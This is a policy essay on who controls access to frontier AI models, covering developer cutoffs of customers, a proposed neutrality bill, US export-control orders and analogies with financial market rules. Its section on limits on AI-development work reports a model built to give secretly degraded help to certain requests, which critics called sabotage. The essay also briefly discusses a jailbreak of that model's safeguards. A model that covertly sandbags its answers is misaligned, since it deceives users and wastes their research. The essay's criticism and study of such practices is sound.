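A company that sells a coding assistant built on Claude competes with Anthropic's own, Claude Code. Anthropic therefore supplies a competitor and decides what that competitor pays and when it gets each new model. In *AI Neutrality*, a Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator paper, Ramzanali and Rajan (2026) argue that the law should stop model makers from using this position against their customers. They cite an estimate that Anthropic received 40% of spending on model APIs in 2025, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%. All three also sell coding assistants.

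Some developers also own stakes in their customers. OpenAI's start-up fund invested in Harvey, a legal start-up that uses OpenAI's models among others, so OpenAI would gain if Harvey got a new model before other legal start-ups. Ramzanali and Rajan don't show that OpenAI has favoured Harvey. In their nearest example, the US Federal Trade Commission found that a large cloud provider had given a start-up lower priority for scarce chips to serve a model maker the provider had partnered with.

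Dinneen and Vagle (2026) warn in *Replacement Through Knowledge Acquisition* that a developer could also use customers' prompts and files to learn their business and then enter it, though they say it is unclear whether any developer does this. OpenAI and Anthropic promise not to train on business customers' content without permission, but Dinneen and Vagle think these promises may not cover information that a developer derives from how customers use the model. Customers would also find a breach very hard to detect.

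### What early access is worth

A builder with early access can launch its product first and report problems while the developer still has time to fix them. The builder may also influence what the developer tries to improve. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 reports results on CursorBench, a test named after the coding assistant Cursor, and on a private set of legal tasks from Harvey. A developer that runs a customer's tests is more likely to notice when a new model gets worse at that customer's work. But Anthropic doesn't say whether it changed the model because of these results.

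Little evidence shows how early access affects sales. Ramzanali and Rajan assert that small leads quickly grow into lasting control of a market, but they don't measure how a few weeks' lead affects a product builder. One of their own figures suggests that leads may not last, at least for model makers. OpenAI's share of API spending fell from half at the end of 2023 to about a quarter two years later. Mosk measured the effect of access on security work, not on sales.

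The value of early access depends on how many of the customers who switch later return, so someone would need to measure that. Suppose, as an invented example, that two coding assistants have 100,000 subscribers each, and one gets a new model nine weeks before the other. If 2% of the second company's remaining subscribers switch to the first each week, it loses about 16,600 by the end of the nine weeks. If they all return once the second company has the model too, the first has gained about 85,000 subscriber-weeks. If none return, the first gains another 865,000 over the following year, which makes early access worth about ten times as much, even before counting later years.

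### Windsurf and OpenAI

In 2025 Anthropic cut off two companies. The first was Windsurf, a coding assistant that used a version of Claude by default. In April Windsurf had annual revenue of about $100 million, and OpenAI was in talks to buy it for $3 billion. In early May the press reported that OpenAI and Windsurf had agreed on a deal. Less than a month later, Anthropic withdrew most of Windsurf's access. Windsurf's chief executive, Varun Mohan, said the company had less than five days' notice before losing nearly all the Claude 3 capacity it bought directly from Anthropic, according to DevX's *Anthropic cuts Windsurf's access to Claude*. Some of Windsurf's users left for competitors.

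Anthropic's co-founder Jared Kaplan confirmed that the company cut Windsurf's access to Claude mainly because of OpenAI's reported purchase of Windsurf, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news*. He said that "it would be odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI" and gave limited computing capacity as another reason. A shortage could explain why Anthropic cut somebody's access, but not why it chose Windsurf. Anthropic may also have wanted to protect Claude Code, but it kept supplying Cursor, which also competes with Claude Code and had taken an early investment from OpenAI's fund. This suggests that the prospect of OpenAI owning Windsurf mattered more.

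Windsurf lost its access to Anthropic's models, and some customers, because OpenAI was expected to buy it, but OpenAI never completed the purchase. Google paid $2.4 billion to hire Windsurf's leaders and license its technology, and another coding company, Cognition, bought the rest. By November Windsurf was offering Anthropic's models again.

In August, Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's access to Claude after finding that OpenAI engineers had used Claude Code while preparing GPT-5, according to *Claude API Controversy* (Crouse, 2025). Anthropic's terms forbid customers from using its models to develop competing products. The Decoder's *Anthropic blocks OpenAI from accessing Claude models over alleged contract breach* reports that OpenAI had connected Claude to its internal tools and compared it with its own models on coding, writing and safety. OpenAI replied that testing rivals' models was standard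 practice, and that Anthropic could still use OpenAI's API. Anthropic said it would keep giving OpenAI access for benchmarking and safety evaluations, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Revokes OpenAI's Access To Claude Over Terms of Service Violation*.

It is hard to permit benchmarking while forbidding product development, because one test can serve both. If OpenAI found that Claude solved 70 of 100 coding tasks and its own model solved 55, the same results would identify at least 15 tasks that Claude solved and OpenAI's model didn't, which OpenAI could then work on improving.

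A ban on competing products also covers more customers each time Anthropic enters a new market. Read literally, it could already apply to any company that uses Claude to build a coding assistant. Anthropic sells to such companies, so it evidently doesn't enforce the ban that way, but they depend on Anthropic continuing to tolerate them. The restrictions can also affect a customer's customers. In January 2026, Anthropic acted to stop xAI, a rival developer, from using Claude through Cursor, according to press reports that Ramzanali and Rajan cite.

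### Limits on AI-development work

With Fable 5, Anthropic began using the model itself to enforce its ban on building competing models. The original system card said that Fable would give less effective help with tasks such as designing AI chips or building systems for pretraining, the main phase of a model's training. Users would not be told, as an excerpt in Willison (2026) shows. Anthropic expected the restriction to affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations, according to a passage quoted in Zvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

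The effect on those organisations could have been large. If they made up 0.1% of customers and each sent an average amount of traffic, the limits would have affected about 30% of their requests. If they each sent ten times the average, which is plausible for companies that train models, the share would still have been about 3%.

Anthropic says it was worried about speeding up other developers, whose models might be as dangerous as its own but have weaker safeguards. It admits it is uncertain how serious this risk is. But its documents also suggest a commercial motive. The revised system card calls the first version "competitive use safeguards", and Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, a guide for programmers, defines the restricted category as help with developing competing AI models.

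A rule based only on safety could exempt any developer that was careful enough, including one that competed with Anthropic. Anthropic doesn't appear to offer such an exemption. Its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, introduced in September, described verification programmes for life sciences and cybersecurity but mentioned none for AI development.

Researchers objected within hours of Fable 5's release. Goldman (2026) collected their complaints in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the policy "appalling". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, said it strengthened the argument that AI safety was hype to justify monopolistic behaviour. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI objected that Anthropic would still use its best model for frontier research while sabotaging others who tried. Behnam Neyshabur,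 who had co-led Anthropic's project to build an AI scientist, feared that people developing AI for cancer research would get worse help. Anthropic says the limits are narrow and shouldn't affect the vast majority of AI research.

Hidden limits can damage research more than an open refusal. A researcher who gets a poor answer can't tell whether the idea was bad, the model made an ordinary mistake or Anthropic interfered, and may abandon a good method. Anthropic's customers had some reason to be suspicious, because developers had complained earlier in the year that unannounced changes to Claude Code made it worse.

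Anthropic apologised the day after the release and promised to make the limits visible. It explained that visible safeguards take longer to make robust because people can probe them, while hidden ones could be narrower and let it launch sooner with few false alarms. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude*, welcomed the change but wanted Anthropic to drop this category of refusals entirely.

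In Anthropic's apps, flagged requests now get the same visible fallback as those about cybersecurity, while flagged API requests get a refusal that names the category. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation* lists the restricted work for Fable 5 and 5.1 as systems for training across many computers, AI chip design, and low-level software for certain unusual chips.

Harmless machine-learning work can trigger these refusals. One outside researcher found that Fable blocked anything involving pretraining, even on toy models. Anthropic also charges for refusals in this category when the model has written nothing, which it doesn't do for cybersecurity refusals. It says that charging discourages large-scale attempts to get around the safeguards, and that it measures few false alarms in this category. But a customer flagged by mistake pays for the refusal and then for the other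 model's answer.

*Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* defends Anthropic's right to refuse such work, even if its motives are partly competitive, but calls secretly giving worse answers a serious mistake. The distinction is a good one because a developer that openly refuses a rival loses a sale and leaves the rival free to go elsewhere, while one that secretly gives worse answers keeps the rival's money and may also mislead honest researchers.

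### The neutrality proposal

Ramzanali and Rajan have drafted a bill that would forbid "unjust or unreasonable discrimination" between similarly situated customers of a model. It covers price, speed, usage limits, reliability and the versions of a model each customer can use, so it would apply to early access. The developer's own products, and companies it has financial ties with, would count as customers. Under the bill, Anthropic couldn't give Claude Code better terms than a comparable coding assistant from another company. The bill probably wouldn't cover models that only Anthropic's researchers use, so developers could still keep their internal models from rivals.

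The bill would also ban a developer outright from favouring its affiliates when computing capacity is short, charging customers for switching to another model, or using confidential information from a customer's app to compete with it. The developer would have to publish its prices and its policies on refusing service and setting priorities.

The duty would apply to anyone who offers a foundation model, however small the company. The bill defines such models so broadly that a start-up's online spam filter might count. Another proposal, the American Innovation and Choice Online Act, would apply only to large platforms that regulators designate. A similar threshold would suit a rule aimed at companies with real power over their customers.

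English courts have imposed a duty similar to equal treatment on inns since at least the fourteenth century, and American law later applied it to railways, telephone networks, banks and broadband providers. The bill's wording follows the Communications Act of 1934. Models differ from these services in one important way, because a rival developer can use a model's answers to train its own model.

Developers would not have to serve companies controlled by foreign adversaries or companies on certain sanctions and security lists. Ramzanali and Rajan also want an exception for misuse, but the draft mistakenly exempts developers from protecting against malicious activity, instead of allowing them to refuse service to protect against it. This wording is easy to fix. The draft has no general exception for limited capacity, though a developer could presumably still ration access if it didn't favour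 its affiliates.

The bill doesn't define "similarly situated", and most disputes would be about what that phrase means. Ramzanali and Rajan say their rule would have stopped Anthropic from cutting off Windsurf. Anthropic could reply that a company about to join OpenAI is not in the same position as an independent one. The limits on Fable apply to a type of request, regardless of who sends it, so a court would have to decide whether that counts as equal treatment when the burden falls mainly on companies that train models.

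### What competition law requires now

A rejected customer has little recourse under American competition law. Dinneen and Vagle expect courts to treat most conditions on access as part of a supplier's right to choose its business partners. A developer may also use its power in one market to enter another, unless doing so creates a dangerous probability of a monopoly there.

The main exception comes from a 1985 Supreme Court case, *Aspen Skiing*. A company that owned three of the four ski areas in Aspen stopped offering a joint ticket with the owner of the fourth, and the court upheld a ruling that this was unlawful. In *Trinko* (2004), the court described *Aspen Skiing* as close to the limit of what the law forbids. Windsurf could have pointed out that Anthropic, too, had ended an existing and presumably profitable arrangement. But Anthropic received 40% of API spending or less, so it probably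 would not have counted as a monopolist, and Windsurf could offer its users other companies' models.

European law goes further. Under the *Bronner* judgment of 1998, a dominant company may have to supply a competitor if its product is indispensable and a refusal would eliminate all competition from that competitor. In a 2025 case about Google's Android Auto, the Court of Justice dropped the indispensability requirement for platforms designed for outsiders to use. A model's API is arguably such a platform. The court accepted that a security threat or technical impossibility could justify a refusal.

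These duties apply only to dominant companies, and under the European Commission's guidance, dominance is unlikely below a 40% market share. Dinneen and Vagle add that the EU's Digital Markets Act, which sets rules for large platforms in advance, doesn't list AI services, and that ordinary competition cases can take years. Windsurf, by comparison, had a new owner about six weeks after it lost access.

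### Equal treatment without simultaneous release

Developers could still stage access under a rule that required them to treat similar applicants equally, but not under one that required them to give everyone access on the same day. Under the first rule, Anthropic could give Mythos to defenders before other customers, provided that it published its criteria, applied them to every applicant and told rejected applicants why it had refused them.

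Project Glasswing shows why published criteria matter. Its launch partners included Google and Microsoft, which have both invested in Anthropic. They also maintain some of the world's most widely used software, which is a good reason to admit them. Outsiders can't tell how much the investments or the software influenced their selection. In June, Anthropic estimated that for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. If it had published that threshold as an entry requirement in April, a company with 200 million users could have challenged its exclusion.

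If too many applicants qualify, the developer can still choose fairly. With room for 20 of 50 companies, it could draw lots or give each company 40% of the capacity it asked for. A lottery would suit commercial testing, where the main benefit is a few weeks' lead over competitors. For urgent security repairs, it makes more sense to start with the most widely used software.

The same approach to the decisions described above might require the following:

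| Decision | What equal treatment might require |
|---|---|
| Defenders get Mythos first | One published test for all companies with critical software |
| Selected customers try Fable 5 before launch | An open call for testers, with no preference for affiliates |
| Windsurf loses Claude | A published rule on customers that rivals are buying, applied to all of them |
| OpenAI loses Claude | The same enforcement against every developer that uses Claude in this way |
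| Fable limits AI-development work | Visible refusals, and a way to apply for an exemption |

A developer's objection that explaining refusals helps attackers hardly applies to a commercial dispute. Anthropic publicly explained why it cut off Windsurf, and the explanation contained nothing useful to attackers.

Developers also lack the computing capacity to serve everyone. That shortage justifies waiting lists and smaller allocations, but not giving the available capacity to affiliates.

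The best argument for letting developers refuse competitors is about investment. Frontier models are expensive, and OpenAI and Anthropic have both reported annual losses in the billions. A developer that has to help rivals build a replacement for its model may earn too little to justify creating the next one. The Supreme Court warned in *Trinko* that forced sharing can discourage investment. The argument is strong in the case of OpenAI, which was about to release a competing model, but weaker for Windsurf, which paid for Claude and brought it more users. A law could let developers refuse companies that train competing frontier models while protecting those that only build applications, although some application companies will later start training such models themselves.

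A minimum notice period would be a more modest protection, and the neutrality bill doesn't include one. With 90 days' notice instead of five, Windsurf could have tested other models and moved its customers over gradually. Anthropic would have had to reserve some capacity for three more months, but Windsurf would have been paying for it.

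## Who should decide which outsiders are admitted?

American AI developers used to decide mostly for themselves who could use their frontier models. In 2025, for example, Anthropic cut off most of Windsurf's access to Claude with less than five days' notice. A year later, a US government order led Anthropic to switch off its two newest models within hours. The government now sometimes decides who gets access too, and several proposals would give the decision to an independent body or to a regulator that has to follow published rules.

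### From a voluntary preview to an order

The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, gave federal agencies 60 days to design a voluntary scheme for reviewing new models. The director of the National Security Agency, which runs US electronic intelligence, would decide which models were "covered", using a classified test of hacking ability. A developer could then give the government a covered model for up to 30 days and work with officials to choose the "trusted partners" who would get it next. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reports that an earlier draft had asked for 90 days. The final order also rules out using the scheme to create a compulsory licence.

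The order places the 30 days before the trusted partners get access, though news reports usually describe them as the last month before public release. If the partners then had exclusive access for nine weeks, as in Project Glasswing, the public would wait about 13 weeks in total.

Ten days later, on 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic by letter to stop every foreign national from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which the company had released three days earlier. The order applied inside and outside the United States and covered Anthropic's own foreign staff, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). PYMNTS reported in *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models* that the letter threatened criminal charges.

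Officials acted after learning that Amazon's researchers had got past Fable's safeguards. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports the two sides' conflicting accounts of how serious this was and what happened before the letter. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said the government had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic had refused. He compared the result of the jailbreak to a working cyberweapon. Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow trick, which amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. In Anthropic's later tests, much weaker models found the same flaws, which supports its view of the danger but doesn't show whether it had refused an earlier request.

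On 26 June the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, let Mythos 5 return to organisations named in an annex to a second letter, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On the same day OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 for only about 20 customers. OpenAI said in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that the government had asked for a limited preview and that it had shared the participants' names with the government. Roytburg and Nolan (2026) report in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* that OpenAI proposed names, officials gave feedback and customers needed clearance. A White House official later denied that OpenAI had needed anyone's permission, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

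That denial is hard to take at face value after what happened to Anthropic. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told Congress that companies now knew the government had "tools at our disposal" if they didn't follow the voluntary route (S&P Global, 2026).

Commerce lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them. According to DW, Lutnick's letter cited Anthropic's promises to look for and fix security risks and to cooperate with the government. OpenAI scheduled the general release of GPT-5.6 for 9 July, 13 days after its preview began, as Holmberg (2026) reported in *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay*.

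### The unpublished framework and the Accord

The administration finished its voluntary review framework by the August deadline but decided not to publish it. An official said that just because material is unclassified doesn't mean it is something "we are going to broadcast" (Axios, *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft.

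Public knowledge of the framework comes from people who attended briefings, quoted in Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026). The framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that pose national security risks, but it defines neither condition clearly. During the 30-day review, the developer would have to keep the model in a high-security environment, limit its own employees' access and log who used it. Several officials would share the review, with no single office in charge. It is unclear who the trusted partners would be, or whether they could include foreign governments.

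Open-weight models are exempt, so a developer could avoid the review by publishing its weights. Few companies would give away their best model just to escape a month's delay, but the exemption means officials would examine a model its maker can switch off and not an equally capable one that anyone can download.

On 9 September, 28 organisations from across the political spectrum asked Trump to publish the framework. In their letter, released by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), they accepted that some parts might have to stay secret but wanted to see its standards, requirements and structure. They also argued that rules known only to the largest AI companies would put smaller and open-source developers at a disadvantage. In practice, a start-up can't prepare for a threshold it has never seen, and a security firm can't apply to be a trusted partner without knowing the criteria.

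Then, on 29 September, Trump and the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new name for AI. The companies agreed to monitor their models, set up an internal team to check the monitoring, hire an outside auditor and have a board committee oversee this work. Trump called the Accord morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The Accord does not provide for a government-appointed auditor or a common test, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes.

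The companies have since agreed to have the team and the auditor in place by 31 December 2026. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and each company aims to hold its first board committee review by then, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). A federal task force that Trump announced on 4 October has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), so its deadline falls around the same time.

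None of the Accord's four layers concerns who may use a model. The August framework is still the government's main policy on that question, and the people it affects can't read it.

### Is using a model an export?

Commerce issued its June order through an "is informed" letter, a private notice to a company that it now needs a licence for something. Commerce had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but according to Rozenshtein this was the first time it had used export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

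Suppose a programmer in Lyon asks Fable to check some code. To call this an export, the government has to identify what was exported. Legally, the best candidate is the model's weights, because they are the technology itself, but the programmer never receives them. A control on weights would mainly affect Anthropic's own foreign employees. Fable's answer could also be the export, since export rules cover information necessary to develop or use a controlled item. An answer that helped someone build an attack tool might therefore count, but that reasoning doesn't extend to an answer about a spreadsheet.

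The June order went further and treated any use of the model as an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this hard to reconcile with the export rules. For foreign nationals inside the United States, the government relies on "deemed exports", under which releasing technology to a person counts as sending it to their home country. But the Commerce Department explained in 2016 that potential access to technology is a release only if it reveals the technology, and it has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules.

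Commerce could answer that distillation lets users extract a model's abilities, which makes access equivalent to release. The essay compares this to ordinary software. A skilled person can reconstruct something like the source code from a finished program, yet the rules explicitly exclude finished programs from deemed exports. The distillation argument would also justify a much narrower order. Distillation requires thousands or millions of answers, so the government could have limited heavy use, or use by particular companies, without banning a student who asks ten questions a day.

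The order had other legal weaknesses. The regulation it cited concerns military intelligence in a set of countries that includes China and Russia, but the order applied to every foreign national. On 18 June, two Democratic and two Republican members of the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) asked Lutnick for evidence of such military use. They also asked whether his department had held the consultation the law requires before it controls an emerging technology. In January the House had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many members thought existing law didn't cover it. A company called Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June, but Commerce lifted the order a week later, so there was little left for a court to block.

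Rozenshtein considers the government's legal theory plausible on its face, while the Harvard essay calls it novel and uncertain. Both descriptions are reasonable, because the government has a good case for controlling weights, an arguable one for controlling dangerous answers and a weak one for controlling all use.

The rule barred only foreigners, but Anthropic shut off both models for everyone because it couldn't tell which users were foreign. A company can roughly block a country by internet address, though the R Street Institute notes that users can easily disguise their location. Nationality is harder to check because it doesn't depend on where a person is. The rule barred a French engineer in San Francisco but not an American in Paris, and neither had shown Anthropic a passport to open an account. If Anthropic had 100 million foreign users, a check that caught 99.9% of them would still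 have left 100,000 with illegal access. The company faced criminal penalties under the letter and had no time to build any check, so switching off both models was the only safe way to comply.

The letter of 26 June avoided the problem by naming organisations. It also covered their foreign employees and Anthropic's, according to *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026). A developer can enforce a list of organisations, and its own vetting programmes already work this way.

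### How allies, customers and experts reacted

The June order cut off European organisations that had only just gained access to Mythos. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* argues that the order will strengthen the wish for "AI sovereignty", a country's control over the models it depends on. It cites a British group including BAE Systems that plans a sovereign frontier model, and a European Commission package to build up Europe's own AI infrastructure. Plans of this size take more than a few days to prepare, so the order can't have caused them, but it gave their supporters a very good example.

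Five members of the U.S. Senate (2026) made a similar argument in August. They warned that customers who can't predict whether an American model will be available will plan around it, and that some will choose Chinese models instead. They cited the share price of one blacklisted Chinese developer, which roughly doubled after 12 June, but a share price can double for many reasons. Their reasoning about customers is more persuasive, since a hospital or bank that builds a model into its daily work has to consider that it might lose access on a Friday evening. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advised companies that stayed with American models to consider whether they needed to check the nationality of employees who use AI.

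Security experts mostly opposed the order. Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer at Facebook's parent company, reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research and found no risks beyond those posed by other public models. He told reporters that "pretty much nobody in the cybersecurity industry" saw a factual basis for the order, according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review*. Government testers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had also examined Fable's safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

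OpenAI accepted its limited preview but said such a process shouldn't become "the long-term default", because it kept the best tools from defenders and foreign partners. Anthropic believes the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but under a law with clear and fair procedures. It also warned that withdrawing models over narrow jailbreaks would halt new releases across the industry.

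The administration's allies were divided. Two weeks after defending the order against Anthropic, Sacks warned that the country would depart from its pro-innovation strategy "at our peril", as quoted in Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies*.

### How the deciders compare

| | Developer | Government | Independent or regulated body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Knows the model and its safeguards best, but sees little secret intelligence | Has intelligence about attackers, but it may not reach the official who decides | Depends on its staff and on what developers must show it |
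| Conflicts of interest | Sells access and competes with some applicants | Buys AI itself and can reward or punish companies | Serious if developers choose and pay it |
| Speed | Days or weeks to admit, minutes to suspend | Hours to block, 18 days to restore in June | Mostly untested, probably slower |
| Reasons | Partly published criteria, often brief refusals | Few in June, and an unpublished framework since | The law could require them |
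| Appeal | To the same company | Private negotiation or a lawsuit | The law could provide one |

The last column looks best partly because the kind of body it describes mostly doesn't exist yet. The nearest working example is the European Union's AI Office, which can demand information from developers and evaluate their models under powers set out in published law. RUSI contrasts these published powers with the classified threshold in the American order. But the AI Office doesn't pick the models' first users, so it offers little evidence of how well such a body would handle admission.

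The US government's main problem in June was that it didn't use the knowledge it had. CAISI had worked on Fable before its launch, but the officials who received the jailbreak report had taken no part in earlier safety evaluations, according to *Check Before Launch*, a paper for the think tank Third Way (Sexton, 2026). Kessler told Congress that the order went through no interagency review and didn't need one. After press reports that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House, he also denied that a phone call had prompted the order. Amazon's motives are hard to judge because it invests in Anthropic, supplies it with computers and also makes AI models of its own.

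The government's conflict of interest was plainer. In February Trump had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company refused to let them be used for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the June order. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could find the same flaws but faced no such order. This doesn't prove that the government was punishing Anthropic, because Mythos was a stronger model and officials held back OpenAI as well two weeks later. But the government published no standard, so nobody outside it can rule out punishment.

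An independent body would also have problems. Sexton points out that some government agencies take years to approve a product, while AI companies release new models every few months. A year-long review would end well after open-weight models had caught up. If developers paid private auditors to do the reviews, those auditors might be too lenient because they want to keep their clients.

Toh and Jain see similar trade-offs. Developers can classify their own models quickly, but nobody verifies the classifications. Thresholds that governments write into law are authoritative but slow and coarse. They prefer to have an independent body certify each model against published criteria.

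The decisions also differ enough that one body needn't make them all. A developer is well placed to choose testers for a new coding model, perhaps under a duty to treat competitors fairly. Someone without a commercial stake should set the level of danger at which a model needs vetted users, and should hear appeals from people the developer rejects. A government needs some power to act overnight, since a serious jailbreak could cause harm before a hearing is held. The June order lacked a time limit, a written explanation and a quick way to challenge it. The five senators asked the administration to explain its plans for notice, rebuttal and appeal.

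### What other rules would have changed in June

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), released on the same day as the executive order, proposes that CAISI be required to evaluate the most capable models before public release. CAISI could recommend changes but couldn't block a release, and developers would publish the findings and their response. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead. Third Way wants a regulator or licensed auditors to vet every frontier model, with power to stop a release, and wants defenders of critical infrastructure to get access first. Toh and Jain would sort AI systems into three tiers, for learning, exploration and frontier work, with tighter conditions on users at each successive tier.

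Applied to the events of June, the proposals would probably have worked like this:

| Proposal | Launch of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | After Amazon's report | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's blueprint | Anthropic decides, after a CAISI evaluation | Anthropic decides what to fix | General release after the evaluation or its deadline |
| Third Way's vetting | Defenders get Mythos; Fable waits for clearance | The reviewer can block Fable for a limited time | Defenders first, then everyone after clearance |
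| Toh and Jain's tiers | Vetted organisations only, if the regulator classifies the underlying model | The regulator can tighten conditions | Vetted organisations only for the strongest version |

OpenAI's plan would have helped OpenAI most, since officials would have had no say over its first 20 customers. It might have changed little for Fable, because CAISI had already tested the model, though the public would at least have seen the findings. Khan (2026), in a critique that shares the blueprint's title, points out that CAISI's capacity to finish by the deadline limits how strong the evaluation can be. Sexton puts CAISI's budget at $15 million and wants it to be at least $100 million a year.

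Two days before the shutdown, Anthropic had proposed a stricter system, modelled on aviation safety, in which the government could block or reverse a release that failed its tests. Officials could still have recalled Fable under that system, but only if it had failed them.

Third Way's version would have delayed Fable, perhaps by weeks, but given its users more confidence that it would stay available. The result would depend on who did the vetting. Under the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that relies on licensed auditors, an auditor who finds an imminent catastrophic risk must tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours, who can then suspend the model. Amazon's finding would hardly have met that standard. If it had, the decision would have gone to Commerce Secretary Lutnick, who also signed the June letter.

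The tiers would have made the biggest difference, and not in the public's favour. Toh and Jain assign a system to the highest tier that any of their criteria indicates, even if its purpose is harmless. Fable and Mythos share an underlying frontier model. If a regulator had classified that model on its own, ordinary customers would have lost Fable indefinitely, not for 18 days. If it had classified Fable together with its safeguards, registered users might have kept access. Toh and Jain don't settle which of these a regulator should classify, although the practice of selling one model in two versions depends on the answer.

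None of these plans alone would have prevented the June letter, because they all leave the government's export-control powers in place. Congress would have to say that the new process replaces those powers for hosted models, or at least limits when officials can use them.

Whoever decides would also need an agreed way to judge how bad a jailbreak is. Anthropic has begun drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The draft scores a jailbreak on how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find. Anthropic's own tests suggest that Amazon's technique would have scored low on the first criterion. But Anthropic wrote the draft after the dispute, and the scale would apply to its own products, among others, so a public body should probably have the final say over the scoring.

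## How far does the comparison with access to financial markets hold?

Financial regulators have long decided who may use a powerful system, on what terms, and who pays when something goes wrong. Three of their arrangements resemble controls on access to AI models. Brokers check customers' orders before sending them to a stock exchange, much as a developer checks requests before a model answers them. Disclosure rules limit what a company may tell favoured investors before it tells everyone else. The United States can shut foreign banks, or whole countries, out of the dollar system, as it briefly shut foreigners out of two AI models in June 2026.

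Writers on AI have mostly used the last of these comparisons. Rohozinski, in *Sovereignty by Download*, treats financial sanctions and limits on AI access as two cases of the same thing. The economists Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026), in *Understanding Geoeconomics in a Volatile World*, say their theory of financial power also applies to AI. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, borrow a different idea from finance, that the law should regulate large AI developers as companies, whatever models they make. This doesn't settle who may use the models. The next two parts apply the American rules on orders and disclosure, which were written for shares, to AI models. This is a thought experiment that no one has published as a proposal.

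### Checking orders before they reach the market

Most investors can't send orders straight to a stock exchange, so a broker sends them under its own identifier. By 2010, some brokers were letting large customers such as hedge funds use that identifier to trade directly, sometimes with no checks, which traders called "naked" access. The broker was legally responsible for every trade but might not know about one until afterwards. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, gives an example of the danger in *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010). A faulty program that placed 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20, would place 120,000 orders worth $720 million if nobody noticed for two minutes.

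The SEC ended naked access with Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule. Before an order goes out, the broker's systems must reject it if it would exceed a preset credit or capital limit, if its price or size looks wrong, or if it seems to duplicate another order. They must also block anyone who isn't allowed to trade that security, and only people the broker has approved may use the system. The broker must keep the checks under its "direct and exclusive control", because some brokers had relied on customers' assurances that they had their own. The broker may hand certain checks to a customer that is itself a registered broker and better placed to do them, but it remains responsible. Its chief executive must certify each year that the controls comply with the rule.

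The rule had been in force for about a year when one broker's checks failed. On 1 August 2012 Knight Capital, which handled about a tenth of trading in listed American shares, made more than 4 million unwanted trades in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the loss to a software update. A technician installed new code on seven servers but missed an eighth, and nobody checked the work. The eighth server still contained a trading function that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the update reused the switch that turned it on. The function originally stopped trading once it had filled a customer's order, but in 2005 Knight moved the code that tracked how much had been filled and never retested the function. When 212 customer orders triggered it, it kept sending new orders to the market for each of them.

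Knight had several chances to prevent this. Its systems sent staff 97 e-mails about the error before the market opened, but nobody acted on them. The account that collected the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but exceeding it didn't block further orders. Knight's main monitoring tool showed trades only after they happened and relied on someone watching the screen. The SEC (2013) announced a $12 million penalty, its first under the rule.

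A developer that reviews its logs only after a model has answered is like Knight's staff, who could see the damage but not stop it. Anthropic's classifiers for Fable meet a higher standard because they can intervene before the user gets an answer. Where the check happens also matters. Knight checked customers' orders when they arrived, but the fault came later, when its own software turned 212 orders into millions. An AI agent can likewise turn one harmless-looking request into thousands of actions, so a developer that checks only the request may miss the harmful action.

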